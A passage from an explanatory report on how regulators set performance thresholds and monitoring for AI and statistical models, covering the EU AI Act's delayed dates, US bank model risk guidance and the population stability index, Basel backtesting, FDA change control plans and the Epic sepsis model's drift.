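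As in Canada, the rules on changes don't cover drift, which the Act leaves to the company's monitoring plan.

### The plan template and the missing standards

The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan and a "list of elements to be included" by 2 February 2026, as the older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* shows. The Omnibus removed this requirement, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council call the template voluntary, but the plan itself is still compulsory.

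Supporters of a voluntary template argue that it lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That makes sense for many details, as a company with one fraud tool doesn't need the same procedures as one with fifty products. But a binding list of what plans must contain could have required a threshold and still let each provider set its value. The voluntary template may yet include a threshold, and many providers will probably use the template because it is the safest way to show that their plan is adequate, but a provider that prefers a vague plan can still write its own.

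| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits and credit |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and template on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

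Providers have three months between the template and the start of the duties for Annex III uses. The Omnibus postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set most of their requirements, but it did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, treats both articles as having applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026, which follows from the legal wording. The practical effect seems small, since the classification rules don't apply yet and the Omnibus exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

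Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which are European standards drafted at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. The quality management draft was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still cited the late standards as a reason for the new dates.

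Like NIST's framework, a finished risk management standard has to serve many uses, so it may not contain the numerical threshold the benefits office needs. It could still specify how a provider should choose one, how many cases a test needs and what evidence an authority will accept.

### The argument over the delay

The case for the delay is that providers and deployers cannot be expected to prepare for rules that nobody has fully explained. The European Parliament and Council also point to member states that were late in setting up their national authorities. This seems the better argument for delaying some duties, because a benefits office, for example, can't usefully notify an authority of its rights assessment if that authority hasn't been set up.

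The argument is weaker for thresholds. Article 9 requires providers to define their own metrics and thresholds, and a company that sells a fraud tool should already know how often the tool is wrong. It doesn't need a European standard to set a threshold such as "at least 25%" before a test. Without a standard, it risks choosing a method that an authority later rejects, but legislators could have reduced that risk by starting with light penalties.

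Claimants wait at least 16 months longer for the rights assessment, the notice that AI is involved, and the duty to suspend a risky tool. EU data protection law and national law still protect them, but neither replaces monitoring of whether the tool works.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. On thresholds, at least, little has changed. The wording of Articles 9, 13, 15 and 26 is the same as before, so the Omnibus does not resolve any complaint from 2024 that it was too strict or too vague.

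For some systems, the delay is much longer than 16 months. High-risk systems launched before the duties begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For Annex III uses, the cut-off for launch has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the old dates, a benefits tool launched for a public authority in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but it now has until August 2030, nearly three years.

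The same rule gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even if an update would improve the system. Private deployers have no final deadline like the one for public authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose duties the Omnibus deferred. A lender's existing credit model could drift for years without coming under the high-risk rules, because drift makes its results worse without changing its design.

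## Banks: performance thresholds for credit and risk models

An old credit model may escape the EU's high-risk rules, but bank supervisors began overseeing such models decades before the first AI laws. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on all types of models, best known by its Fed number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies rescinded all of this guidance on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

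Banks had good reasons to start early. A bank makes the same kind of lending decision thousands of times, records each one and eventually learns how much money it made or lost. It also loses money from many of its model's mistakes, whereas claimants bear much of the loss from the benefits office's mistakes. But the bank, like the benefits office, sees only some of the outcomes, because it can't observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

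### From a statement of purpose to a threshold

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which car buyers will default (fall seriously behind on their loans). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) states that effective development generally begins with "a clear statement of purpose". The bank might write that the model estimates the chance of default within a year on new car loans, so that staff can set interest rates and refuse the riskiest applicants. If the bank later wants to use the model for boat loans, it should first consider further analysis and review its controls.

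The bank also judges how material the model is, based on its purpose and its exposure, which is roughly how much business depends on the output. A model used for $5 billion of car loans needs closer checks than one used for $20 million of boat loans. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material, such as a boom in boat sales.

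Materiality serves as a risk tier, but it ranks models mainly by what they could cost the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of procedures for bank examiners that predates SR 26-2, uses the broader phrase "adverse consequences". A model that screens applicants for a small loan programme for people with poor credit might be immaterial to a large bank but matter a great deal to the people it turns down. Consumer protection and fair lending laws still apply, but a bank following SR 26-2 could reasonably give that model its lightest monitoring.

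Once the model is in use, the bank compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. For example, it might find that 4.5% of borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 3%. According to the Federal Reserve text, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model if it finds material errors, or persistent deviations outside its "established performance thresholds". This wording assumes the bank already has thresholds, but the agencies don't tell banks to set them or suggest how much deviation to allow. They do mention that validation, the formal check of whether a model works, can inform judgments about acceptable ranges.

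They don't define "persistent" either, and it makes a large difference. Suppose the bank checks every quarter, and an accurate model has a 5% chance of falling outside the threshold through bad luck. If the bank acts on a single breach, it can expect a false alarm about once every five years. If it waits for two breaches in a row, and the quarters are independent, the chance for any given pair is much smaller:

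0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But the bank then keeps approving loans with a broken model for at least three more months. Neither choice is obviously right, and SR 26-2 allows both.

When a model no longer performs as expected, the bank can also add an overlay, a manual correction to the output. If the car-loan model keeps predicting 3% and the bank expects 4.5%, it can add 1.5 percentage points. This is quick and often sensible. However, if the bank then monitors the corrected figure, the alerts stop even though the model itself has not improved, and it may still rank applicants badly. Under the FDIC procedures, examiners consider whether management relies on large overlays. A bank could make that check easier by tracking the model's error with and without the overlay.

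The agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code or data behind a model it buys from a vendor. They still describe it as sound practice for the bank to validate the model, monitor it and compare its output with real outcomes. A bank is better placed to do this than most deployers because it knows which borrowers repaid, even if it doesn't know how the vendor calculated the score.

### Guidance that no bank has to follow

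According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced SR 26-2, the agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, even for those organisations. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly weaker, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism.

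Under a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule defining that phrase. The OCC (2026) explained that examiners must put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. A missing threshold looks at first like a documentation problem, so an examiner would probably have to connect it to a material financial risk before objecting. By then, borrowers may already have defaulted on the car loans.

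The FDIC's examination module of October 2025 was much more direct. Examiners were to consider whether a bank's policies set out "thresholds/targets for model accuracy" and the actions required if performance deteriorates. They could also check whether test results were within the bank's own error tolerance and, if not, whether management had a plan. Under other procedures, examiners looked for ways around a threshold, including failed models still in use, findings toned down so that a model would pass, and pressure on the people who validate models.

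The module still let each bank set its own numerical thresholds, and examiners did not have to use every procedure at every institution. Its current status is unclear because the FDIC rescinded the main guidance it cites, the 2017 version, in April, but the announcement does not mention the module. Examiners could still ask the same questions, since the module also refers to general safety and soundness standards, but they would find it harder to insist on an answer.

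There is a reasonable case for the softer guidance. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, which is a lot of work for a small bank with a few stable models. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require annual validation by community banks. SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary with the model's purpose, the amount of change and the available data, so a bank can focus on its most important models. But the agencies could have made these changes and still kept the question of whether a large bank has a limit for its most important models, which a bank can answer in a sentence.

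### The population stability index

The car-loan model predicts default within a year, so its blind period lasts a year. In the meantime, many banks compare the new applicants with the ones they had when they built the model, using the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bands by score and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the expected share of applicants in band i, aᵢ is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors have the same sign, so every change in a band adds to the total. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests that the bank should recalibrate or rebuild the model. Some teams put the upper line at 0.2 instead.

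Say the bank expected 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high-risk band. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%:

low: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022

medium: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0

high: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

PSI = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

There is no alarm, although the high-risk band has grown by half. Even if that band had doubled to 40%, and the low-risk band had shrunk by the same amount, the index would be 0.24, just under the upper threshold.

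Whether this matters depends on how risky the bands are. Suppose 1% of low-risk borrowers default, 3% of medium-risk borrowers and 10% of high-risk borrowers, and that the bank lends to all of them. The expected default rate was

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.4%

and it is now

0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.3%

The bank should expect about a quarter more defaults. If the shift runs the other way and the shares become 60%, 30% and 10%, expected defaults fall to 2.5%, but the index is 0.09, higher than before. The index doesn't show whether risk rose or fell, and it weights changes in the shares by their proportional size rather than by their cost to the bank.

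The bank could base a better threshold on its own goal. If it had set a limit of 4% on the expected default rate, a shift from the low-risk to the high-risk band would break that limit once the high-risk share reached about 27%. The index would then be about 0.03, less than a third of the lower customary threshold. The customary thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are rules of thumb that aren't based on this bank's tolerance for losses.

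Nor do the lines allow for sample size. Singh's experiments with unchanging income data, in which small daily samples set off the index again and again, have a fairly simple explanation. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo worked out the index's behaviour in a 2020 article on its statistical properties. When nothing has changed, it follows approximately

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²

where n is the number of new applicants, m is the number in the baseline, and χ² is a chi-squared variable, a standard measure of random variation, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For ten bands and a baseline of 10,000 applicants, this gives:

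| New applicants | Average index with no real change | Value that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A lender with 100 applicants a month would cross the 0.1 threshold on the population stability index by chance in roughly one month out of three. If the lender had 10,000 applicants a month, an index of 0.05 would be far above anything chance would produce, but the lender could do nothing because the index would still be below the threshold.

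Replacing the fixed thresholds with a purely statistical one, such as the last column of the table, would clearly help the small lender. But the large lender would get an alarm for almost any seasonal change, however harmless, so it would still have to decide how costly a shift must be before anyone acts.

Finally, the index misses concept drift. If interest rates rise and borrowers in every band start to default twice as often, the index could stay near zero while losses double. It therefore can't replace outcomes analysis.

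### Basel's traffic light

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank capital, built a threshold the other way round in 1996, starting from the goal. Its test is for the models that banks use to estimate trading losses. Each day the model gives a limit that the day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. The next day the bank knows the result, so there is almost no blind period. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce

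250 × 0.01 = 2.5

losses beyond the limit, which the Committee calls exceptions. An accurate model can also have a bad year. If the days are independent, the chance of five or more exceptions is

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.108

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee sorted the possible results into three zones. The table also shows what happens to a model whose limit is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%.

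| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model | Model with twice as many exceptions | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% | 2.00 |

The Committee started the yellow zone at five exceptions because that is the lowest count where an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts at ten, where that probability reaches 99.99%. An accurate model has an 89% chance of four or fewer exceptions and a 96% chance of five or fewer. If the goal had been a limit that losses exceed on 2% of days instead of 1%, the same rule would have started the yellow zone at nine. The Committee still had to choose the 99% confidence level, the 95% cutoff and the 250-day period, but anyone who knows those choices can check the threshold.

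The response is also fixed in advance. The last column gives the multipliers in the Committee's current standard, which binds banks only once countries put it into their own law. The multiplier scales up the capital that a bank must hold against trading losses. Five exceptions raise it by 13% and ten raise it by a third, so a bad model costs the bank money even if its managers ignore the problem. A bank in the yellow zone can try to persuade its supervisor that the exceptions were bad luck, but in the red zone the supervisor normally presumes that the model is flawed.

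The table shows that a model producing twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. The Committee could have caught more of these models by starting the yellow zone at four exceptions, but about a quarter of accurate models would then have ended up there. With only 250 days of data and such rare events, any threshold will miss many inaccurate models or flag many accurate ones.

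Another weakness is that the test assumes exceptions are independent. Market turmoil tends to last, so a bank can have five exceptions in a fortnight and none for the rest of the year. When the pandemic hit markets in early 2020, banks had many exceptions at once. The EU then let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not come from deficiencies in the model. This was defensible, since raising capital requirements during a crisis can make it worse. The threshold stayed at five while the authorities changed what counted towards it, although the exclusion was public and had an end date, unlike a manager's private decision to raise a limit.

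A lender could use the same reasoning for the car-loan model, although Basel's method is easier to copy than its numbers. If the model predicts that 3% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 30 defaults. If the bank sets an alarm at 40 defaults, an accurate model would trigger it about 4% of the time. But the results take a year to arrive, and defaults are even less independent than trading losses, because a single factory closure can push dozens of borrowers into default together. The bank would therefore need a wider margin or a separate forecast for recessions.

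### Canada, the UK and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept closer to the approach of SR 11-7 and cover AI more fully. In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published guideline E-23, which covers insurers as well as banks. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025.

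| | Status | Generative AI | What it adds to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | In force, not enforceable | Excluded | Action may follow persistent deviations |
| Canada, E-23 | Due to take effect on 1 May 2027 | Not excluded; the definition of a model includes AI methods | Monitoring standards and a route for escalating problems |
| UK, SS1/23 | In force as supervisory expectations | Not excluded | A board-approved appetite for model risk and a named senior manager |
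| Singapore | Proposed in November 2025 | Included, along with AI agents | Controls in proportion to impact, complexity and reliance |

None of the four texts gives banks a general accuracy figure. The British text is the most useful on who is responsible for the threshold a bank sets. If the board has approved how much model risk to accept, a manager who wants to widen a threshold has to reconcile the change with the board's decision. The board may know little about statistics, but it has less reason to loosen a threshold than the team whose model is about to fail.

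Singapore's "reliance" refers to how far an institution depends on the AI's output. It overlaps with the US federal question of whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, but reliance is a matter of degree. A bank whose staff overrule the car-loan model in one in five cases relies on it less than a bank that approves loans automatically. The second bank should probably have tighter thresholds, because no staff are checking for the model's mistakes.

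### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework, and that governance is still needed.

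Both are probably right. A rule about a specific model might well have been outdated within months. But rapid change is a reason to have a threshold, because when a system changes every few weeks, a bank is more often in a position to find that it has got worse.

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to request information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned and noted that it would impose no new rules. In 2021, the agencies and two other regulators had made a similar request, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asking about the use of AI, including machine learning, and how to manage its risks.

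In September 2026, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

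In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls "super intelligence". The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rule-based software from its definition of a model, so the payment agent could easily fall outside traditional model monitoring.

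*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes thresholds and escalation that a bank may adjust according to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. The framework sets no requirements for banks but indicates what an examiner might ask. It also distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause material harm.

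For a payment agent, the rare events matter more. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 payments a month and the bank will tolerate at most 1 in 10,000 going to the wrong account. An accuracy of 99.9% sounds excellent but would mean 100 misdirected payments a month, ten times the limit. Testing for so low a rate takes a lot of cases. If a test of n independent payments produces no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it therefore needs

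n = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

test payments without a single mistake. If the vendor updates the agent every two weeks in a way that could affect payments, the bank can't assume that the last 30,000 results still apply.

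## Medical devices: change plans agreed with the FDA in advance

In the US, a company that makes a medical device with AI in it can agree with the regulator in advance how much testing an update needs, whereas a bank has to work this out for itself when a vendor updates its payment agent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, accepts a predetermined change control plan as part of the application to sell the device. The plan lists the updates the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without applying again.

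The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes generally require another application. That works for a hip implant, but software that improves with every batch of new scans would need frequent applications or become outdated. FDA proposed change plans in 2019, and Congress later wrote them into law. FDA's recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

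### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The company expects to retrain the model once a year.

| Part of the plan | What FDA recommends | For the brain-scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific, testable changes, how often they will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version | Yearly retraining to find more bleeds; support for two more makes of scanner |
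| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance | Test scans that the developers never see; a minimum share of bleeds found |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests control the risks | Retraining may catch smaller bleeds but cause more false alarms in older patients |

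This impact assessment is narrower than the Canadian or European kind, because it covers the effects of changing the device, not the reasons for using it. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The company could plan to support a new scanner, but not to have the device start looking for tumours.

The FDA's recommendations, like the US guidance for banks, are not binding, but an authorised plan is. The FDA warns that deviating from one generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance is looser because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, EU law doesn't specify how detailed the provider's plan must be.

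### An acceptance test

Acceptance criteria are the results an update must achieve before the manufacturer can release it. The company's current version finds 90% of bleeds, a share known as its sensitivity. Under the plan, the lower 95% confidence bound for a new version's sensitivity must be above 85%. The company tests the new version on scans that are known to show a bleed, and it also finds 90% of them. The bound comes from the same formula as in the fraud tool's test under the EU AI Act, but with 1.96 in place of 1.645:

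For 200 scans: 0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.86

For 100 scans: 0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.84

So the new version passes on 200 scans and fails on 100.

Whether the new version passes can depend on the choice of formula. The figure 1.96 comes from a two-sided 95% interval, while a one-sided interval uses 1.645. With 1.645, the bound for 100 scans would be 85.07%, and the new version would just pass. Two more accurate formulas, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, put the bound for 200 scans within a tenth of a percentage point of 85%, one just above and the other just below. A plan that specifies only "95% confidence" therefore lets the company choose a formula after seeing the results.

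A small test can also lead the company to reject a good update. Suppose the new version's true sensitivity is exactly 90%. To pass, it has to find the bleed in at least 179 of 200 scans that show one, so the company would reject an equally good version about 35% of the time. With 400 such scans, this falls to about 10%. But if only 7% of scans show a bleed, the company would need to collect about 5,700 scans to get those 400.

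A sensitivity criterion is not enough on its own, because the company could meet it by lowering the decision cutoff and giving radiologists many more false alarms. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that a gain in one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another. In a hypothetical example from its guidance, the manufacturer of a monitor for intensive care patients wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a "non-inferiority margin" of the original device. This margin is the largest loss of performance that the plan allows. The example uses the placeholders y and z for its numbers, but the FDA wants specific values in a real plan whenever possible.

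The result also depends on which version the manufacturer compares the update with. If the margin is three percentage points and each yearly update lowers sensitivity by two, sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, 86% and 84%. Leaving aside sampling error, every update passes when compared with the version before it, but the second already fails when compared with the original. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which prevents small losses from adding up beyond the margin.

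The maker of Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has updated it under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical endpoints as the original for both sensitivity and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. It also had to be non-inferior to the earlier version in subgroups of patients. An update can meet the original endpoints and still perform worse than the original. For example, if a device had to reach 70% and reached 80%, an update could fall to 75% and still meet the endpoint. The subgroup comparison helps guard against this because it uses the earlier version's performance as the baseline.

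### When an update fails or goes beyond the plan

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if an update misses its criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and not release the update. But the company may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*, an analysis on a law firm's blog, that only an "unresolvable failure" prevents release.

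A second test is sensible if, for example, someone mislabelled the test scans, but it also gives a bad update another chance to pass. A version that finds only 85% of bleeds has about a 4% chance of passing a test on 200 scans, and about an 8% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. The company investigates the failure itself, so it has some incentive to find a cause that permits another test. The plan could reduce this problem by limiting the number of retests and requiring new scans for each.

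The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart that helps manufacturers decide whether a change outside the plan needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In the intensive care example, the manufacturer might find after retraining that the model can now also predict when a patient is about to become unstable. That feature may be valuable, but the plan contains no test for it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before advertising it. The manufacturer also needs the FDA's authorisation to revise the plan, so it can't loosen the criteria on its own after a disappointing test, as a manager in a US bank or agency usually can.

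However, a company that never makes a planned update does not violate its plan. It can leave the old version in hospitals for years.

### A device that gets worse without changing

The acceptance test applies only when the company has a new version to release. Suppose a hospital buys a different scanner, and the brain-scan software now finds 75% of bleeds instead of 90%. Nobody has to test the software, because it is still the version the FDA authorised.

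The guidance covers monitoring mostly through questions to the manufacturer. For instance, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance, how often it will check, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. The FDA also asks whether there is a risk-based plan for monitoring performance in real use "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" A manufacturer can therefore argue that it doesn't need one. A manufacturer can also make drift a trigger for retraining, which would connect monitoring to the change plan, but the trigger works only if someone measures the drift.

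Manufacturers must report serious adverse events to the FDA, but a device's performance may decline slowly without ever causing an event that anyone can identify. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI, argues that the FDA's database can't capture gradual degradation because it isn't a reportable event. Recalls probably have the same weakness, because a manufacturer recalls a device after somebody has found a fault. A low number of recalls could therefore mean that the devices work well or that nobody is checking them for faults.

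FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published that September, covers how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency acknowledged that most evaluation relies on past data or fixed benchmarks, neither of which can predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale. Two of its questions concern thresholds: "What triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation?" and "How do you define and respond to performance degradation in real-world settings?" Comments closed on 1 December 2025. FDA stressed that the request was neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

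The FDA followed it in 2026 with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the agency suggests re-benchmarking modified devices, and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. Re-benchmarking would again come after a modification. A supervisory agent could in principle detect deterioration in an unchanged device, but it would need its own alarm threshold.

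A new FDA rule on manufacturers' quality systems also took effect on 2 February 2026, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The FDA had planned the rule before it asked for comments. According to Baumhardt, the international standard it incorporates, ISO 13485, requires manufacturers to collect information about devices in use and look for trends. This general duty doesn't specify how large a trend must be before someone acts. *AEGIS* found in October that existing frameworks still offered no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifts.

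### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was released without FDA authorisation, so no change plan applied, and it was largely up to hospitals to find out how well the model worked.

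In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published one of the first large independent tests of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

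The model's sensitivity was 33%, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. In 1,000 hospital stays, this means roughly:

sepsis cases = 0.07 × 1,000 = 70

sepsis cases flagged = 0.33 × 70 ≈ 23

all patients flagged = 23 / 0.12 ≈ 190

Staff would get about 170 false alarms, and the model would miss 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis.

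Michigan and Epic got different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, imprecise. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, which matters because an early warning is only useful if it comes before then.

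#### Switching it off in April 2020

Michigan's hospital was using the model for live alerts when COVID-19 arrived, and paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to a change in the hospital's patients. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of the virus. A co-author of the letter chaired the hospital committee that paused the alerts. The committee probably helped, since it had the authority to stop the alerts and the nurses had a way to reach it.

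Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, give a more cautious explanation. They compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases in four health systems, including Michigan's. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as hospitals cancelled planned operations, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of this increase could reflect healthier patients staying away, which left a sicker group in hospital.

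That effect could have raised the alert rate to 14% at most. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts. Reaching 21% took about 400 additional alerts a day. The new patients may have been at risk of sepsis, or the model may have flagged COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

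A threshold on the number of alerts could have prompted an earlier review, even if no one knew which alerts were right. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for more than two months. It reached 11% in the week after the first cases and 15% a week later. It would have crossed a 12% limit in that second week, at least a week before Michigan's pause. These figures are averages, though, and Michigan's own may have differed.

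#### The second version

The first version's performance varied widely across other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

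In a 2024 study, the accuracy figure for Epic's sepsis model fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes the computer scientist Jenna Wiens, who suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Such a model can score well while mostly flagging cases doctors already know about. Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients.

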